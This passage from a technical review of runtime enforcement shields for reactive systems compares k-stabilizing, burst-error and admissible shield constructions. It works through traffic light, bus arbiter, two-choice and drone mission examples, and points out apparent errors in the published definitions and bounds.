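| Controller | gg (wrong) | gr | gg (wrong) | gr | gg (wrong) | gr |
| Counter c after the step | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Shield A | rg | rr | rg | rr | rg | rr |

Three errors lead to six deviations, which is exactly m · k. The pattern can continue forever, in which case the first road never gets a green light, although the controller correctly requests one in every second step. The shield still meets its guarantee, because each deviation comes within two steps of an error. Even the original 2015 construction would not enter the fail-safe mode, since c has dropped to 1 by the time each new error arrives.

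When errors occur closer together, the shield is allowed fewer deviations in total because the recovery phases overlap. The next table compares the two constructions for k = 2.

| Steps with errors | Deviations permitted if the counter restarts | Deviations permitted with the fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 10–11, 20–21, 30–31 | the same |
| 10, 12, 14 | 10–15 | the same |
| 10, 11, 12 | 10–13 | from step 10 on, without limit |

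With a restarting counter, three consecutive errors are the least disruptive of these cases. With the fail-safe mode, they are the worst.

### An enforcer for burst errors

*Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error* (Wu, Zeng and Wang, 2016) removes both the fail-safe mode and the counter. Its monitor begins as a copy of the specification. The algorithm redirects each transition that leads to an unsafe state to a new *guess state*, which stands for all the safe states that a corrected output could have reached. It merges transitions that carry the same label, much as in the subset construction, and repeats this until no transition leads to an unsafe state. In the resulting safety game, the shield must copy the design's output when the monitor moves to an ordinary state and change it when the monitor moves to a guess state that replaced an unsafe one. A second product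 component checks that the shield's own outputs satisfy the specification.

The effect appears in a small specification with one input bit, two output bits and two safe states, 0 and 1. When the input is 0, the output 11 is illegal in both states. In state 1, the output 00 is also illegal, whatever the input. The design outputs 11 in steps 3 and 4.

| Time step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
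| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Design's output | 10 | 11 (wrong) | 11 (wrong) | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |
| 2-stabilizing shield (2015) | 10 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| Burst-error shield (2016) | 10 | 01 | 01 | 10 | 10 | 00 | 00 |

The second error sends the 2-stabilizing shield into the fail-safe mode, where it keeps outputting 01. This output is legal but does not depend on the design's outputs. The new shield copies the design's outputs again from step 5.

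Wu and colleagues state that no 1-stabilizing shield exists for this specification, but the automaton they print seems to allow one. In both states, an input of 0 with the output 10 leads to state 0, and every output that is legal in state 1 is also legal in state 0 and has the same effect there. A shield that corrected 11 to 10 could therefore copy whatever correct output came next and would never enter the fail-safe mode. The trace is a fair illustration of that mode, but the specification does not require a shield to have it.

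The new monitor also counts more outputs as errors. The 2015 monitor counts an error only if the output is wrong from every tracked state. In the 2016 algorithm, an output that is wrong from even one tracked state leads to a new guess state, so the shield has to change it. This partly explains why the new shield always recovers at once. Some outputs that a k-stabilizing shield would eventually have to copy now count as new errors, and the shield may change them for as long as the uncertainty lasts.

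The 2016 worked example shows the drawback with another rule of the bus arbiter. The arbiter may not start an access in the step right after one when the bus was not ready. Suppose the bus is not ready in step 1 but is ready from step 2 on, and the arbiter sends a start in steps 2 and 3. The start in step 2 is wrong and the one in step 3 is legal. The 2015 monitor uses the actual input of step 2, so it tracks only the state in which a start is allowed, and the shield copies the start in step 3. The 2016 monitor keeps both states after the error. One of them forbids a start, so the shield also has to block the legal start in step 3.

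As printed, the algorithm also redirects only transitions into unsafe states, not transitions that leave the winning region. It would therefore find no shield for the three-state example of the first section. The shield in that example has to act on the step into r₁, but r₁ is still safe, so the 2016 game would force the shield to copy the design's output in that step.

The paper names the Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two outputs differ, as its measure of deviation. But the monitor in the game records only whether the outputs are equal, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their solver tends to pick an arbitrary winning strategy. In the terms of *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019), their shield minimizes deviation locally, that is, only in the current step. *DCSYNTH* (2017), which presents another synthesis method, also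 rejects the k-step window as unsuitable for burst errors.

### Measurements on 27 specifications

Wu and colleagues ran both methods on 27 specifications. They report that the 2015 shield could already handle burst errors on 13 of them, including the traffic light, a Toyota engine control benchmark and all the general specification patterns they tried. It could not handle them on the other 14, which were all sets of arbiter properties. In the table below, G followed by numbers lists the arbiter's guarantees in a set, and G3 is the locked-transfer rule.

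| Specification | States | 2015 shield handles burst errors? | 2015 shield: states, seconds | 2016 shield: states, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter, G1+2+3 | 12 | yes | 22, 0.1 | 22, 0.1 |
| Arbiter, G1+3+4 | 15 | no | 231, 55.6 | 640, 97.6 |
| Arbiter, G1+2+3+5 | 18 | no | 370, 191.8 | 1,405, 61.8 |
| Arbiter, G8+9+10 with the largest bound | 588 | no | 3,278, 2,274.2 | 7,859, 2,271.5 |
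| p occurs within 512 steps | 515 | yes | 515, 509.1 | 515, 54.4 |
| p before r once q has occurred, within 12 steps | 14 | yes | 753, 6.3 | 27,338, 1,414.5 |

On the 14 sets where the old shield failed, the new one had between 0.8 and 3.8 times as many states. Larger shields need little extra memory because hardware stores the state in binary, so 3,278 states need 12 bits and 7,859 need 13. The logic that computes the next state can grow faster than the memory, but the paper does not report gate counts.

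Some of the shorter synthesis times come from an optimization that Wu and colleagues added. It first solves the two component games separately, one for correctness and one for minimum deviation, and then starts the combined game from the product of their winning regions. Without it, the 515-state specification took 511 seconds, about the same as with the 2015 method. But the optimization does not explain every gain. For G1+2+3+5, the 2016 method took 58.4 seconds without it, compared with 191.8 seconds for the 2015 method.

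*Safety Guards* later gives a trace of a burst error in a car. If the driver presses the brake while already pressing the accelerator, the car must brake and close the throttle. In steps 7 and 8 the controller leaves the throttle open. The shield closes it both times, then copies the controller again in step 9. The trace confirms that the shield works, but it does not distinguish the two methods, because the 2016 results list the 2015 shield as also able to handle burst errors for the engine and brake properties.

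### With and without the fail-safe mode

By 2017 the fail-safe mode was no longer the default. Könighofer and colleagues define k-stabilizing shields for any number of wrong outputs and offer the fail-safe mode as an option for when errors are rare. Without it, after a second error the monitor tracks every state reachable from the current set through a correct output. At the crossing this adds no new set, because a single error from RR already leads to the set of all three states. In a larger specification, each further error can lead to new sets.

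The 2017 construction also replaces the counter with a flag. An error switches the flag on, and the shield can switch it off at the next output that the monitor accepts. To win, the shield must reach a state with the flag off infinitely often. Under the printed rules, if the controller at the crossing sent gg forever, the monitor would count an error in every step, the flag would never go off, and no shield could win. The fail-safe version avoids this problem because it counts the fail-safe state as a success. Könighofer and colleagues also report finite bounds for shields without the fail-safe mode, so their tool presumably handles endless errors in a way that the printed rules omit.

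They compared the two versions on six sets of arbiter properties, P1 to P6.

| Set | Guarantees | States | With fail-safe mode: k, seconds | Without: k, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | G1 | 3 | 1, 0.1 | 2, 0.1 |
| P2 | G1+2 | 5 | 1, 0.1 | 2, 0.6 |
| P3 | G1+2+3 | 12 | 1, 0.1 | 5, 0.26 |
| P4 | G1+2+4 | 8 | 2, 7.8 | 2, 12 |
| P5 | G1+3+4 | 15 | 2, 65 | 5, 117 |
| P6 | G1+2+3+5 | 18 | 2, 242 | 5, 325 |

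For three further sets, they report that no finite k exists, although Wu and colleagues list a k-stabilizing shield for one of them, G1+2+4+5.

The table lists higher values of k for shields without the fail-safe mode, but for P1 to P3 the missing mode cannot be the cause. The figures with the mode are the same as those from 2015, and a 1-stabilizing shield of the 2015 kind never enters the fail-safe mode, so removing it should leave k at 1. The 2016 results are consistent with this, since they list the 2015 shield for G1+2+3 as able to handle burst errors. Every set with k = 5 contains the locked-transfer rule, and the sets without it have k = 2. The four beats of a transfer therefore seem to count toward k, perhaps because the flag-based construction measures the length of the recovery phase and not the number of deviations. The paper does not explain the difference.

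For the three slowest sets, synthesis took 1.3 to 1.8 times as long without the fail-safe mode, and for P6 the difference was 83 seconds. Engineers synthesize the shield only once, but the loss of recovery can affect the system for the rest of its run. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that for the arbiter, faster synthesis does not justify the loss of recovery.

Their results on general specification patterns are less uniform. The most striking case is pattern 10, which requires p before r once q has occurred, with a deadline of 12 steps. With the fail-safe mode, the tool took 5.4 seconds and produced 2,901 gates. Without it, the tool took 168 seconds and produced 49,840 gates, about 17 times as many. Across the 15 rows of their comparison, the shield with the fail-safe mode was smaller in eight, larger in five and the same size in two. All five larger shields were for versions of patterns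 6 and 8 with a deadline. For pattern 8 with a deadline of 256 steps, the shield had 890 gates with the fail-safe mode and 150 without it.

Even for pattern 10, the fail-safe mode is a doubtful explanation for the saving. The figures with the mode are again the same as those from 2015, and Wu and colleagues list the 2015 shield for this pattern and deadline as able to handle burst errors. If they are right, that shield never enters the fail-safe mode, so its small size must have another cause, possibly the solver's arbitrary choice among winning strategies. For the same pattern, the 2016 method produced a shield with 95,357 states without its optimization and 27,338 with it, although both versions give the same guarantee.

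The fail-safe mode can therefore be worth using only under fairly narrow conditions. The smallest k must be above 1, because otherwise the 2015 construction never uses the mode. A shield without the mode must either be too large for the hardware, because a second error enlarges the monitor, or not exist for any acceptable k. Engineers also need evidence that errors will stay at least k steps apart, since a single pair closer together can end recovery for good.

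## A two-choice specification: when no bound on recovery exists

A shield at the crossing can always recover quickly because it can send rr, after which every correct output is legal. Some specifications have no such neutral output, and Bloem and colleagues give an example in the appendix to the extended version of their 2015 paper. It has two output bits and no inputs, and it allows only two kinds of run. The design either sends 10 in every step or keeps the first bit at 0 in every step, so 11 is never legal. A device that has to pick one of two radio channels at start-up and stay on it would follow a rule like this.

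The safety automaton needs three safe states, called START, ONE and ZERO here, and one unsafe state. From START, the output 10 leads to ONE, while 00 and 01 lead to ZERO. Only 10 is legal in ONE, and only 00 and 01 are legal in ZERO. Every safe state has a legal output, so the winning region W contains all three. The specification is *realizable*, which means that some system satisfies it whatever the inputs, such as a circuit that always outputs 10.

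Suppose a fault turns the design's first output into 11. The shield has to replace it with 10 or with an output whose first bit is 0. (The appendix prints the second option as ¬o₂, but the specification requires ¬o₁.) The table shows what happens if the shield chooses one option but the design would have produced the other without the fault.

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | every later step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
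| Design that meant 00 | 11 (wrong) | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| States tracked before the step | START | ONE, ZERO | ZERO | ZERO |
| Shield that chose 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Design that meant 10 | 11 (wrong) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| States tracked before the step | START | ONE, ZERO | ONE | ONE |
| Shield that chose 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |

In the first run, the shield can never copy the design again, because 00 is unsafe once the shield has sent 10. The violation monitor counts no second error, since 00 is the correct output for a design in ZERO. One wrong output therefore makes the shield deviate in every later step. The second run is symmetric. The shield has to choose its first correction before it sees the second output, and whichever it chooses, some design with a single error will make it deviate forever. So no k is large enough, and a realizable safety specification may have no k-stabilizing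 shield. The fail-safe mode makes no difference, because the shield enters it only after a second error.

The distances from the traffic light section give the same result. Changing one output in hindsight would make either design's trace legal, so the violation has severity 1. The number of deviations still grows without limit, so no shield can be optimal under these distances.

This specification still has an ordinary shield. A machine that corrects a first output of 11 to 10, and then sends whatever the automaton allows, is safe with every design and does not change any correct trace. If it guesses right, it deviates only once. Only an error in the first step causes this problem, because after a design has correctly sent 10, the only correct output is 10 again. The shield therefore does not have to guess how to correct a later error, and it can copy the design in the next step.

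### What a failed search can mean

The 2015 counter construction cannot be used to show that no k exists. In its safety game, an error in step 1 lets the shield deviate in steps 1 to k. If a two-choice design sends only correct outputs after that error, the counter reaches 0 in step k + 1, and the shield must then copy an unsafe output. The shield therefore loses for every k, and a larger k only delays the loss.

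For each k it tries, the algorithm finds that the shield has no winning strategy. The result is the same for k = 1 on an arbiter specification that needs k = 2. Since the tool can't tell from a lost game whether a larger k would work or no k would, it raises k until it reaches the user's limit or runs out of time.

This may be what happened with the bus arbiter. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues ran their tool on nine sets of arbiter properties, and three of the runs timed out after 3,600 seconds. They noted that time-outs occurred only when the number of states and signals grew large, and they did not expect this to matter in practice because a system usually has few critical properties. Two years later, Könighofer and colleagues reported that no k-stabilizing shield exists for the three sets that had timed out, and built admissible shields for them instead.

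| Set | States | Inputs, outputs | 2015: search for k | 2017: admissible shield, with / without fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1+2+4+5 | 12 | 3, 7 | over 3,600 s | 45 s / 66 s |
| G2+3+4 | 17 | 3, 6 | over 3,600 s | 98 s / 129 s |
| G1+3+4+5 | 23 | 3, 6 | over 3,600 s | 432 s / 786 s |

Size alone does not explain the time-outs well. G1+2+4+5 has only 12 states, as many as G1+2+3, which the 2015 tool finished in 0.1 seconds. The same tool also finished G1+2+3+5, which has 18 states, in 242 seconds. The number of outputs matters too, since G1+2+4 has only 8 states but six outputs and took 7.8 seconds, and G1+2+4+5 has the most outputs of all. But the 2017 tool handled all three sets in minutes on the same model of processor. A search through larger and larger values of k would explain both results.

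That is still an inference, because the 2015 results list only a question mark for k in these rows, without recording how far the search got. The 2017 finding also conflicts with the k-stabilizing shield that Wu and colleagues list for G1+2+4+5, so the two teams either disagree about that specification or encoded it differently.

### Requiring only that recovery ends

In the same appendix, Bloem and colleagues describe a construction that does settle the question. It drops the number k from the game and determines whether the shield can always end a recovery phase. The 2017 version has four steps.

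1. The flag from the arbiter section, which is on during recovery, replaces the counter. The shield switches it off through an extra output, z, which goes only to the violation monitor and takes effect only if the monitor accepts the design's output in that step.
2. The algorithm solves a safety game on the product of the violation monitor, the deviation monitor and φ. A position is safe if φ is in its winning region and if, whenever the flag is off, the shield copied the design in the step just taken.
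3. From this game the algorithm takes the *permissive* winning strategy, which allows every reply that keeps the play within the game's winning region. It deletes all other replies.
4. In the game that is left, the shield wins if the flag is off infinitely often. A game with this kind of goal, in which a player must visit a given set of positions again and again forever, is called a *Büchi game*.

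Once the shield sets z, it must copy the design until the next error. If it sets z too early, the design can later send a correct output that the shield may neither copy nor change. Step 3 removes such moves in advance, but only step 4 rules out a shield that never sets z, because such a shield never breaks a safety condition. In the two-choice example, it wins the safety game by correcting 11 to 10, leaving the flag on and overruling the design forever.

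In the 2015 version, the flag instead has three values, where 2 stands for any counter value above 1. The extra output lowers the flag from 2 to 1, and the next accepted output lowers it to 0. Bloem and colleagues add two memory bits, one for a visit to an unsafe state and one for a forbidden deviation, and count a position as a success only if neither bit is set. They do this instead of solving a safety game first. Humphrey and colleagues kept the three values in 2016 but solved the safety game separately. The 2017 paper reduced the flag to on and off.

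In the rest of this section, the fail-safe state counts as a success, as it does in the 2017 version with that mode. Unlike the 2015 counter, that version's flag does not distinguish the last step of a recovery phase from earlier ones, so even shield B enters the fail-safe mode if the controller at the crossing sends gg twice in a row. With the counter and k = 1, shield B would never enter that mode.

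Bloem and colleagues point out that a shield could end recovery infinitely often with no bound on how long each recovery lasts. For example, the first could take 2 steps, the second 4, the third 8 and so on. But such a shield would need infinite memory to keep track of how long the next recovery may last. In a Büchi game, a player who can win at all can also win with a *memoryless* strategy, whose reply depends only on the current position and the opponent's latest move.

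A memoryless winning strategy always bounds the length of recoveries. Suppose one of its recoveries lasted more steps than the game has positions. Some position would then occur twice with the flag on throughout. The design could keep repeating the moves it made between the two occurrences, the shield would give the same replies, and the flag would stay on forever, which means the strategy would not be winning. So if the shield can win the Büchi game, some finite k exists, and it is no larger than the number of positions.

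### Counting the steps to recovery

To solve the game, the algorithm sorts positions into levels. Level 0 contains the positions with the flag off, together with the fail-safe state. Level 1 contains the remaining positions from which the shield can reach level 0 in one step, whatever input arrives and whatever the design sends. Level 2 contains the remaining positions from which the shield can force play into level 0 or 1 in one step, and so on until no new positions qualify. The positions that have a level form the *attractor*. From a position at level n, the shield can guarantee that recovery is over within n steps.

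The shield must be able to reach level 0 repeatedly, because the design can err again. The algorithm therefore checks every position in level 0. If the design can make a move to which every reply by the shield leads to a position without a level, the algorithm removes the original position from level 0 and recomputes all levels. It stops when there are no more positions to remove. The shield can win from the positions that still have a level.

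Suppose that in the two-choice game the world is in ONE, the monitor tracks ZERO and the flag is on. If the design sends 00, the only legal reply is 10, and the play returns to a position of the same kind. So this position has no level, and neither does its mirror image. After a first output of 11, the design can force the play into one of these two positions, whichever correction the shield picks. The algorithm therefore removes the initial position from level 0. In the next round the initial position gets no level either, so the shield cannot win from it, and the algorithm reports that no k exists. The position after a correct first output of 10 stays in level 0, because the shield can repair any error there in one step.

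At the crossing, every position the shield can reach has a level. If the lights are in RR and the controller sends gg, the monitor tracks all three safe states, and the three possible corrections lead to different levels.

| Correction of gg | Worst next output of the controller | Level after the correction | Deviations at most, counting the error step |
|---|---|---|---|
| rr | none, the shield can copy them all | 1 | 1 |
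| gr | rg | 2 | 2 |
| rg | gr | 2 | 2 |

Shield A makes the correction rg, and its second deviation is the step through rr. The flag turns off only in a step without a deviation, so a correction that leads to level L allows at most L − 1 further deviations. Including the error step, the total is at most L deviations, the same count as in the 2015 definition of k.

### Whether the game yields the smallest k

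Könighofer and colleagues state as a theorem that a system implementing the winning strategy of the Büchi game is a k-stabilizing shield for the smallest possible k. Their proof relies on the claim that winning strategies for Büchi games are *subgame optimal*, meaning they reach the goal as fast as possible from every position. Humphrey and colleagues rely on the same claim in their proof for admissible shields.

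The traffic light example at the start of the 2017 paper shows that the claim is false for winning strategies in general. Shield A's flag turns off within two steps after each error, unless a second error leads to the fail-safe state. Shield A therefore wins the Büchi game, whose winning condition does not depend on how quickly the flag turns off. But shield A needs k = 2, while shield B needs only k = 1.

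The claim does hold for a strategy that always moves to the lowest level it can reach, including in the step where the error occurs. The standard solution of a Büchi game does not guarantee this. Its strategy goes down one level at a time while the flag is on. When the flag is off, the play is already at its goal, and the strategy may choose any reply from which it can still win. The flag is off when the shield picks its correction, so at the crossing it could pick rg, which leads to level 2, and then descend from 2 to 1 to 0, as shield A does.

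If the shield also picks the lowest level when it corrects an error, every recovery is as short as its starting position allows. The theorem's claim about the smallest k then follows. Take the longest recovery that such a shield needs, and let q be the state of the world when the error occurs. The shield has sent only correct outputs on the way to q, so a faultless design could have sent the same ones, and any other shield would have had to copy them. An error at q would leave the other shield with at least as many possible continuations to allow for. It could not guarantee a shorter recovery, so no shield has a smaller k.

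In 2015 Bloem and colleagues suggested building a shield from the Büchi game, measuring its k, and then using the counter construction to try smaller values until no shield exists. This search must end, because it starts from a k known to work and goes down. They did not claim that the game itself gives the smallest k.

However, their way of measuring k can overstate it. They take k from the number of rounds in the level computation, which corresponds to the highest level in the game. At the crossing, the highest level is 2 because the game includes the positions after the corrections gr and rg, which shield B never enters. The measured k is still an upper limit on the recovery time of a shield that goes down the levels. If the 2017 tool measured k in the same way, that could explain why its results without the fail-safe mode list k = 2 and k = 5 for arbiter properties whose 2015 shields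 needed only k = 1.

### What the Büchi game costs

Let N be the number of states of φ, including unsafe ones. The game has the same parts as the counter game, except that a two-valued flag replaces the counter. Könighofer and colleagues therefore count at most m = 4 · N · 2ᴺ positions and at most m² edges. The time to solve a safety game grows with the sum of the number of positions and the number of edges, and the time to solve a Büchi game grows with their product. The table gives these bounds for a specification with three states, such as the one with r₀, r₁ and rₓ in the first section.

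| Quantity | Formula | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, m | 4 · N · 2ᴺ | 96 |
| Edges, m² | 16 · N² · 2²ᴺ | 9,216 |
| Büchi game, m · m² | 64 · N³ · 2³ᴺ | 884,736 |
| Bound printed in 2017 | N³ · 2ᴺ | 216 |
| Bound printed in 2016 | 2ᴺ | 8 |

Neither printed bound follows from the figures in its own proof. The 2017 bound cubes N but not 2ᴺ. Such bounds omit constant factors like the 64, but the missing exponent changes the growth rate. For large N, adding one state to φ multiplies the derived bound by about eight and the printed one by about two. The 2016 bound is smaller than even the number of positions in the game. Humphrey and colleagues also undercount those positions. They print (2 · 2ᴺ + N) · 2 · N, but their monitor has a three-valued flag and so can have up to 3 · 2ᴺ states. For N = 3, their formula gives 114 positions, while the correct limit is 144.

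Under the corrected bound, solving the Büchi game takes longer in the worst case than a single round of the counter construction, which takes time proportional to k² · 2²ᴺ · N². But one Büchi game replaces the whole search over k. In theory, the tool could also stop the search once k exceeds the number of positions, since no recovery has to last longer than that. For the 17 states of G2+3+4, that limit would be about 8.9 million, and the counter makes the game larger each time k increases.

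Actual running times are far below the worst-case bound. For the 12 states of G1+2+4+5, the derived bound is about 7.6 · 10¹⁵ elementary steps, but the 2017 tool finished in 45 seconds. One reason is that few of the possible sets may occur. In the two-choice example, the monitor can reach only 4 of the 16 possible sets. Another reason is that the tool stores the game as binary decision diagrams, a data structure that can represent a large set of positions compactly and lets the tool process the whole set at once.

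## A drone mission planner: admissible shields

A specification can have shields even when the shield loses the Büchi game, but none of them can guarantee that it will recover and stop deviating. Humphrey and colleagues met this case while planning missions for an unmanned aerial vehicle, or drone, and proposed admissible shields in response. The shield still wins the safety game, so it always has a legal correction, and the drone obeys every rule however long a deviation lasts. If the shield lost the safety game as well, no machine could enforce the rules, so no shield would exist.

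### Fifteen waypoints and six rules

The map has 15 waypoints, named loc1 to loc15, and three tall buildings that the drone should not fly over. It also shows a restricted zone in which flight may be dangerous, the path of a possible adversary, and two ground sensors that report nearby targets. A human operator gives orders such as monitoring a certain place, and a planning program turns them into one waypoint command per time step. The operator and the planner together are the design, and the shield sits between them and the drone's autopilot. The design's inputs are three bits, one for each sensor and one for a low battery. Its output is the number of the next waypoint, written in four bits. The shield enforces six rules:

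1. The drone may fly only to a directly connected waypoint.
2. It may not stay at a waypoint with poor communication.
3. It must leave the restricted zone within two time steps.
4. It may visit the adversary's path at most once in any three time steps.
5. If the first sensor reports a target, the drone must visit loc1 within seven steps. For the second sensor, it must visit one of loc5 to loc8.
6. Once the battery is low, the drone must reach the landing site at loc14 within ten steps.

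Humphrey and colleagues expect errors from several sources. A tired operator may forget a rule. The planner may contain a bug, or may not have been written to follow the rules. The software that translates commands for the autopilot may also corrupt a waypoint, as may the radio link.

### One order to loiter

In the published run the drone starts at loc3, and the operator orders it to monitor loc12. Both loc11 and loc12 lie in the restricted zone. The table numbers the steps from the first command.

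| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's command | loc11 | loc12 | loc12 (wrong) | loc13 | loc12 |
| Shield's command | loc11 | loc12 | loc15 | loc14 | loc15 |

In step 3 the planner commands the drone to loiter at loc12. That would be its third step in the restricted zone, so the shield sends it to loc15 instead. The planner gets no feedback about the correction and keeps issuing commands as if the drone were at loc12. When the operator asks for loc13, the planner commands loc13, which is connected to loc12 but not to loc15, so the shield sends the drone to loc14, which is connected to both loc15 and loc13. (In the paper, the drone flies to loc14 "on its way to loc15", apparently a slip for loc13.) The operator then wants the drone back at loc12. The drone can't fly there directly from loc14, so the shield deviates again and sends it to loc15.

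After step 5 the drone is at loc15 and the planner assumes loc12, exactly as after step 3. The same two orders can therefore repeat forever. Every command after step 3 is legal from the position the planner assumes, so a single error has caused an endless deviation. Humphrey and colleagues conclude that no k-stabilizing shield exists for this map.

The drone can return to the position the planner assumes, whereas a wrong guess about the first output in the two-choice example could never be repaired. Suppose the drone is at loc14 while the planner assumes it is at loc13, as after step 4. If the operator now orders it to loiter at loc13, the planner sends loc13 a second time, the drone flies there, and the two positions match again.

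The run shows that the four waypoints loc12 to loc15 form a ring, with loc12 next to loc13 and loc15 and opposite loc14. If the drone stays on this ring and only rule 1 applies, there are just two kinds of mismatch.

| Drone's position | Position the planner assumes | Commands the shield can copy | Command that prolongs the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| loc14 | loc13, one step away | loc13, loc14 | loc12 |
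| loc14 | loc12, two steps away | loc13, loc15 | loc12 |

In either case, one of the planner's three possible commands prolongs the deviation, and the planner again has such a command wherever the shield then sends the drone. The shield therefore cannot force a recovery. But the other two commands end the deviation at once, so it is still worth having the shield attempt a recovery.

### Ranking strategies that cannot force a win

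The classical theory of these games treats all strategies from a losing position as equally bad, so it can't be used to choose among them. In *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, Faella (2008) looked for a way to rank them. He argued that in many applications the second player is not really an opponent. Its behavior may be random or even cooperative, and the model may include moves that it never makes in practice.

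Faella's criterion is *dominance*. One strategy dominates another if it wins in every case in which the other wins, and in at least one case in which the other loses. A case is a starting position together with a strategy of the opponent. A strategy is *admissible* if no other strategy dominates it. In his first example, the player has to visit a position s₀ infinitely often. From s₀ he can move to s₁, where the opponent decides whether to let him return, or to s₂, from which he always loses. Moving to s₁ doesn't guarantee a win, but it wins against an opponent who always lets him return, so it dominates moving to s₂.

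He proved that a strategy is admissible exactly if it both forces a win whenever the player can force one after the play so far, and keeps a win possible whenever the player can still win with the opponent's help.

To see that these conditions are sufficient, suppose that a strategy σ meets both, but a rival ρ beats some opponent who defeats σ. The two plays are the same until σ and ρ choose different moves. At that point no strategy could force a win, because σ would have done so. Some other opponent therefore defeats ρ after the split but helps σ win, so ρ does not dominate σ.

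The theorem leads to a procedure with three steps:

1. Find the winning positions and a winning strategy for them.
2. In those positions, delete every move of the player that the winning strategy does not use.
3. In the game that is left, let the player choose the opponent's moves as well, and compute a strategy that wins with this help.

Faella showed that the procedure returns a memoryless admissible strategy for every Büchi game and takes about as long as solving the game in the ordinary way. Both shield papers use the procedure and cite the conference version of Faella's paper, *Admissible Strategies in Infinite Games over Graphs* (2009).

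The small game in the following table shows what each step contributes. "Recovered" and "stuck" are final positions, and the shield wins if the play stays in "recovered" forever.

| Position | Who moves | Possible next positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | shield | recovered, 3 |
| 2 | shield | 3, 4, stuck |
| 3 | design | recovered, stuck |
| 4 | design | 1, stuck |

In step 1, the shield can force a win from position 1 by moving straight to "recovered". It cannot force one from position 3 or 4, where the design may move to "stuck", or from position 2, which leads only to 3, 4 or "stuck". Step 2 deletes the move from 1 to 3. In step 3 the shield also chooses the design's moves, so it can win from position 2 by going through 3, or through 4 and then 1. The procedure discards the move from 2 to "stuck" because the shield cannot win that way. Without step 2, step 3 would have kept the move from 1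 to 3, since a helpful design would go on to "recovered", and the shield might then have given up a certain recovery for a possible one.

### Dominance by speed

Faella's dominance compares only wins and losses, but a shield should also recover quickly, so Humphrey and colleagues compare distances. When the design plays ρₑ and the shield plays ρₛ, the distance dist(g, ρₑ, ρₛ) is the number of steps from position g to a success position that the play visits infinitely often. The distance is infinite if the play never reaches such a position. One shield strategy now dominates another if its distance is never larger and is smaller in at least one case.

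Faella's theorem does not cover this version, as the traffic light shields A and B show. Both win the Büchi game, so neither dominates the other under Faella's definition, and the three-step procedure could return either. Under the distance definition, B dominates A because B recovers faster. The remedy is again to choose the move with the lowest level, even in the step of the error.

Even dominance by distance does not always favour the fastest recovery. From position 2 in the small game, the route through 3 takes two moves and the route through 4 takes three. But a design might help at 4 and not at 3, in which case only the slower route succeeds. So neither strategy dominates the other, and both are admissible. *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games* (2016) describes admissible strategies for games with numerical outcomes using two values, one antagonistic and one cooperative. In position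 2 the antagonistic value is the same for both routes, since a hostile design can block either. An admissible shield must allow the fastest recovery that cooperation makes possible, so it has to meet a stricter condition than an admissible strategy.

The procedure has a further weakness, which neither shield paper mentions. In a Büchi game, a position counts as winning only if the shield can also recover from every later error. On the drone's map, the initial position is losing. If the planner can fly back to the start using legal commands, which the shield has to copy, every recovered position is losing too. Step 1 then finds no winning positions, step 2 deletes nothing, and step 3 computes the whole shield assuming that the planner helps.

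This can make the shield miss a recovery that it could have guaranteed. Suppose the traffic light controller could legally switch, at some later time, to the two-choice specification. Every position before the switch would then be losing. With a helpful controller, the shield can recover one step after correcting gg to either rr or rg. The procedure would therefore have no basis for choosing rr over rg, although only rr guarantees that recovery.

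### Adverse and collaborative stabilization

The formal definition of an admissible shield applies to each error separately. A shield *adversely k-stabilizes* a trace if it gives the same guarantee for that trace as a k-stabilizing shield. *Collaborative* k-stabilization requires only that recovery within k steps is possible. An admissible shield must adversely k-stabilize every trace for which some shield can do so, and collaboratively k-stabilize all others, with the smallest possible k for each trace.

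The two papers define "possible" differently. Humphrey and colleagues (2016) require that the shield can recover for at least one correct output that may have been intended. Könighofer and colleagues (2017) require that it can recover for every such output. Neither paper applies its definition to the two-choice specification, so the results in the last column are derived here from the wording of the definitions. They assume that the shield corrects a first output of 11 to 10.

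| Definition | Intended outputs it covers | Later behavior it covers | Does the two-choice shield meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | every correct one | all correct behavior | no |
| Collaborative, 2017 | every correct one | at least one correct continuation | no |
| Collaborative, 2016 | at least one correct one | some k correct steps, then every correct continuation | yes |

The shield is admissible under the 2016 definition because the intended output may have been 10, and the shield can then copy everything that follows. The 2017 definition also requires that the shield be able to recover if the intended output was 00, which is impossible once the shield has sent 10. Correcting 11 to 00 or 01 fails in the same way if the intended output was 10. So the two-choice specification has no admissible shield under the 2017 definition. The 2017 synthesis procedure still returns a shield,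 because the shield can win the Büchi game with the design's help. This contradicts the paper's theorem that the procedure always produces an admissible shield.

The 2016 definition has the opposite fault. The correct output that the design "may have meant" can always be the shield's own correction. The design and the world are then in the same state, and a shield that copies every safe output recovers immediately. Because the 2016 count leaves out the step of the error, the smallest k is 0 for every specification that has a shield, so minimizing k gives no reason to prefer one correction to another.

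The drone satisfies the stricter definition in the published run, at least for the two intended outputs on the ring. If the planner meant loc15 in step 3, the shield's correction matches it. If the planner meant loc13, it can send loc14 next, which the drone can reach from loc15. In the story the planner meant loc12, but a planner that had meant loc13 and then loitered there would have sent the same command in step 4. The 2017 definition therefore suits only specifications in which a design can recover after the shield guesses wrong.

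Both papers also appear to contain an error in their definition of a "collaborative subgame optimal" shield. The definition requires that the shield collaboratively k-stabilizes each trace and that no shield *adversely* l-stabilizes it for any l smaller than k. The second condition presumably should say "collaboratively". As printed, it always holds for traces that no shield can adversely stabilize within any bound, so even a shield that recovers needlessly slowly would count as optimal. The definition of an admissible shield avoids this problem by separately requiring the smallest k.

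### Recovery steps and synthesis times

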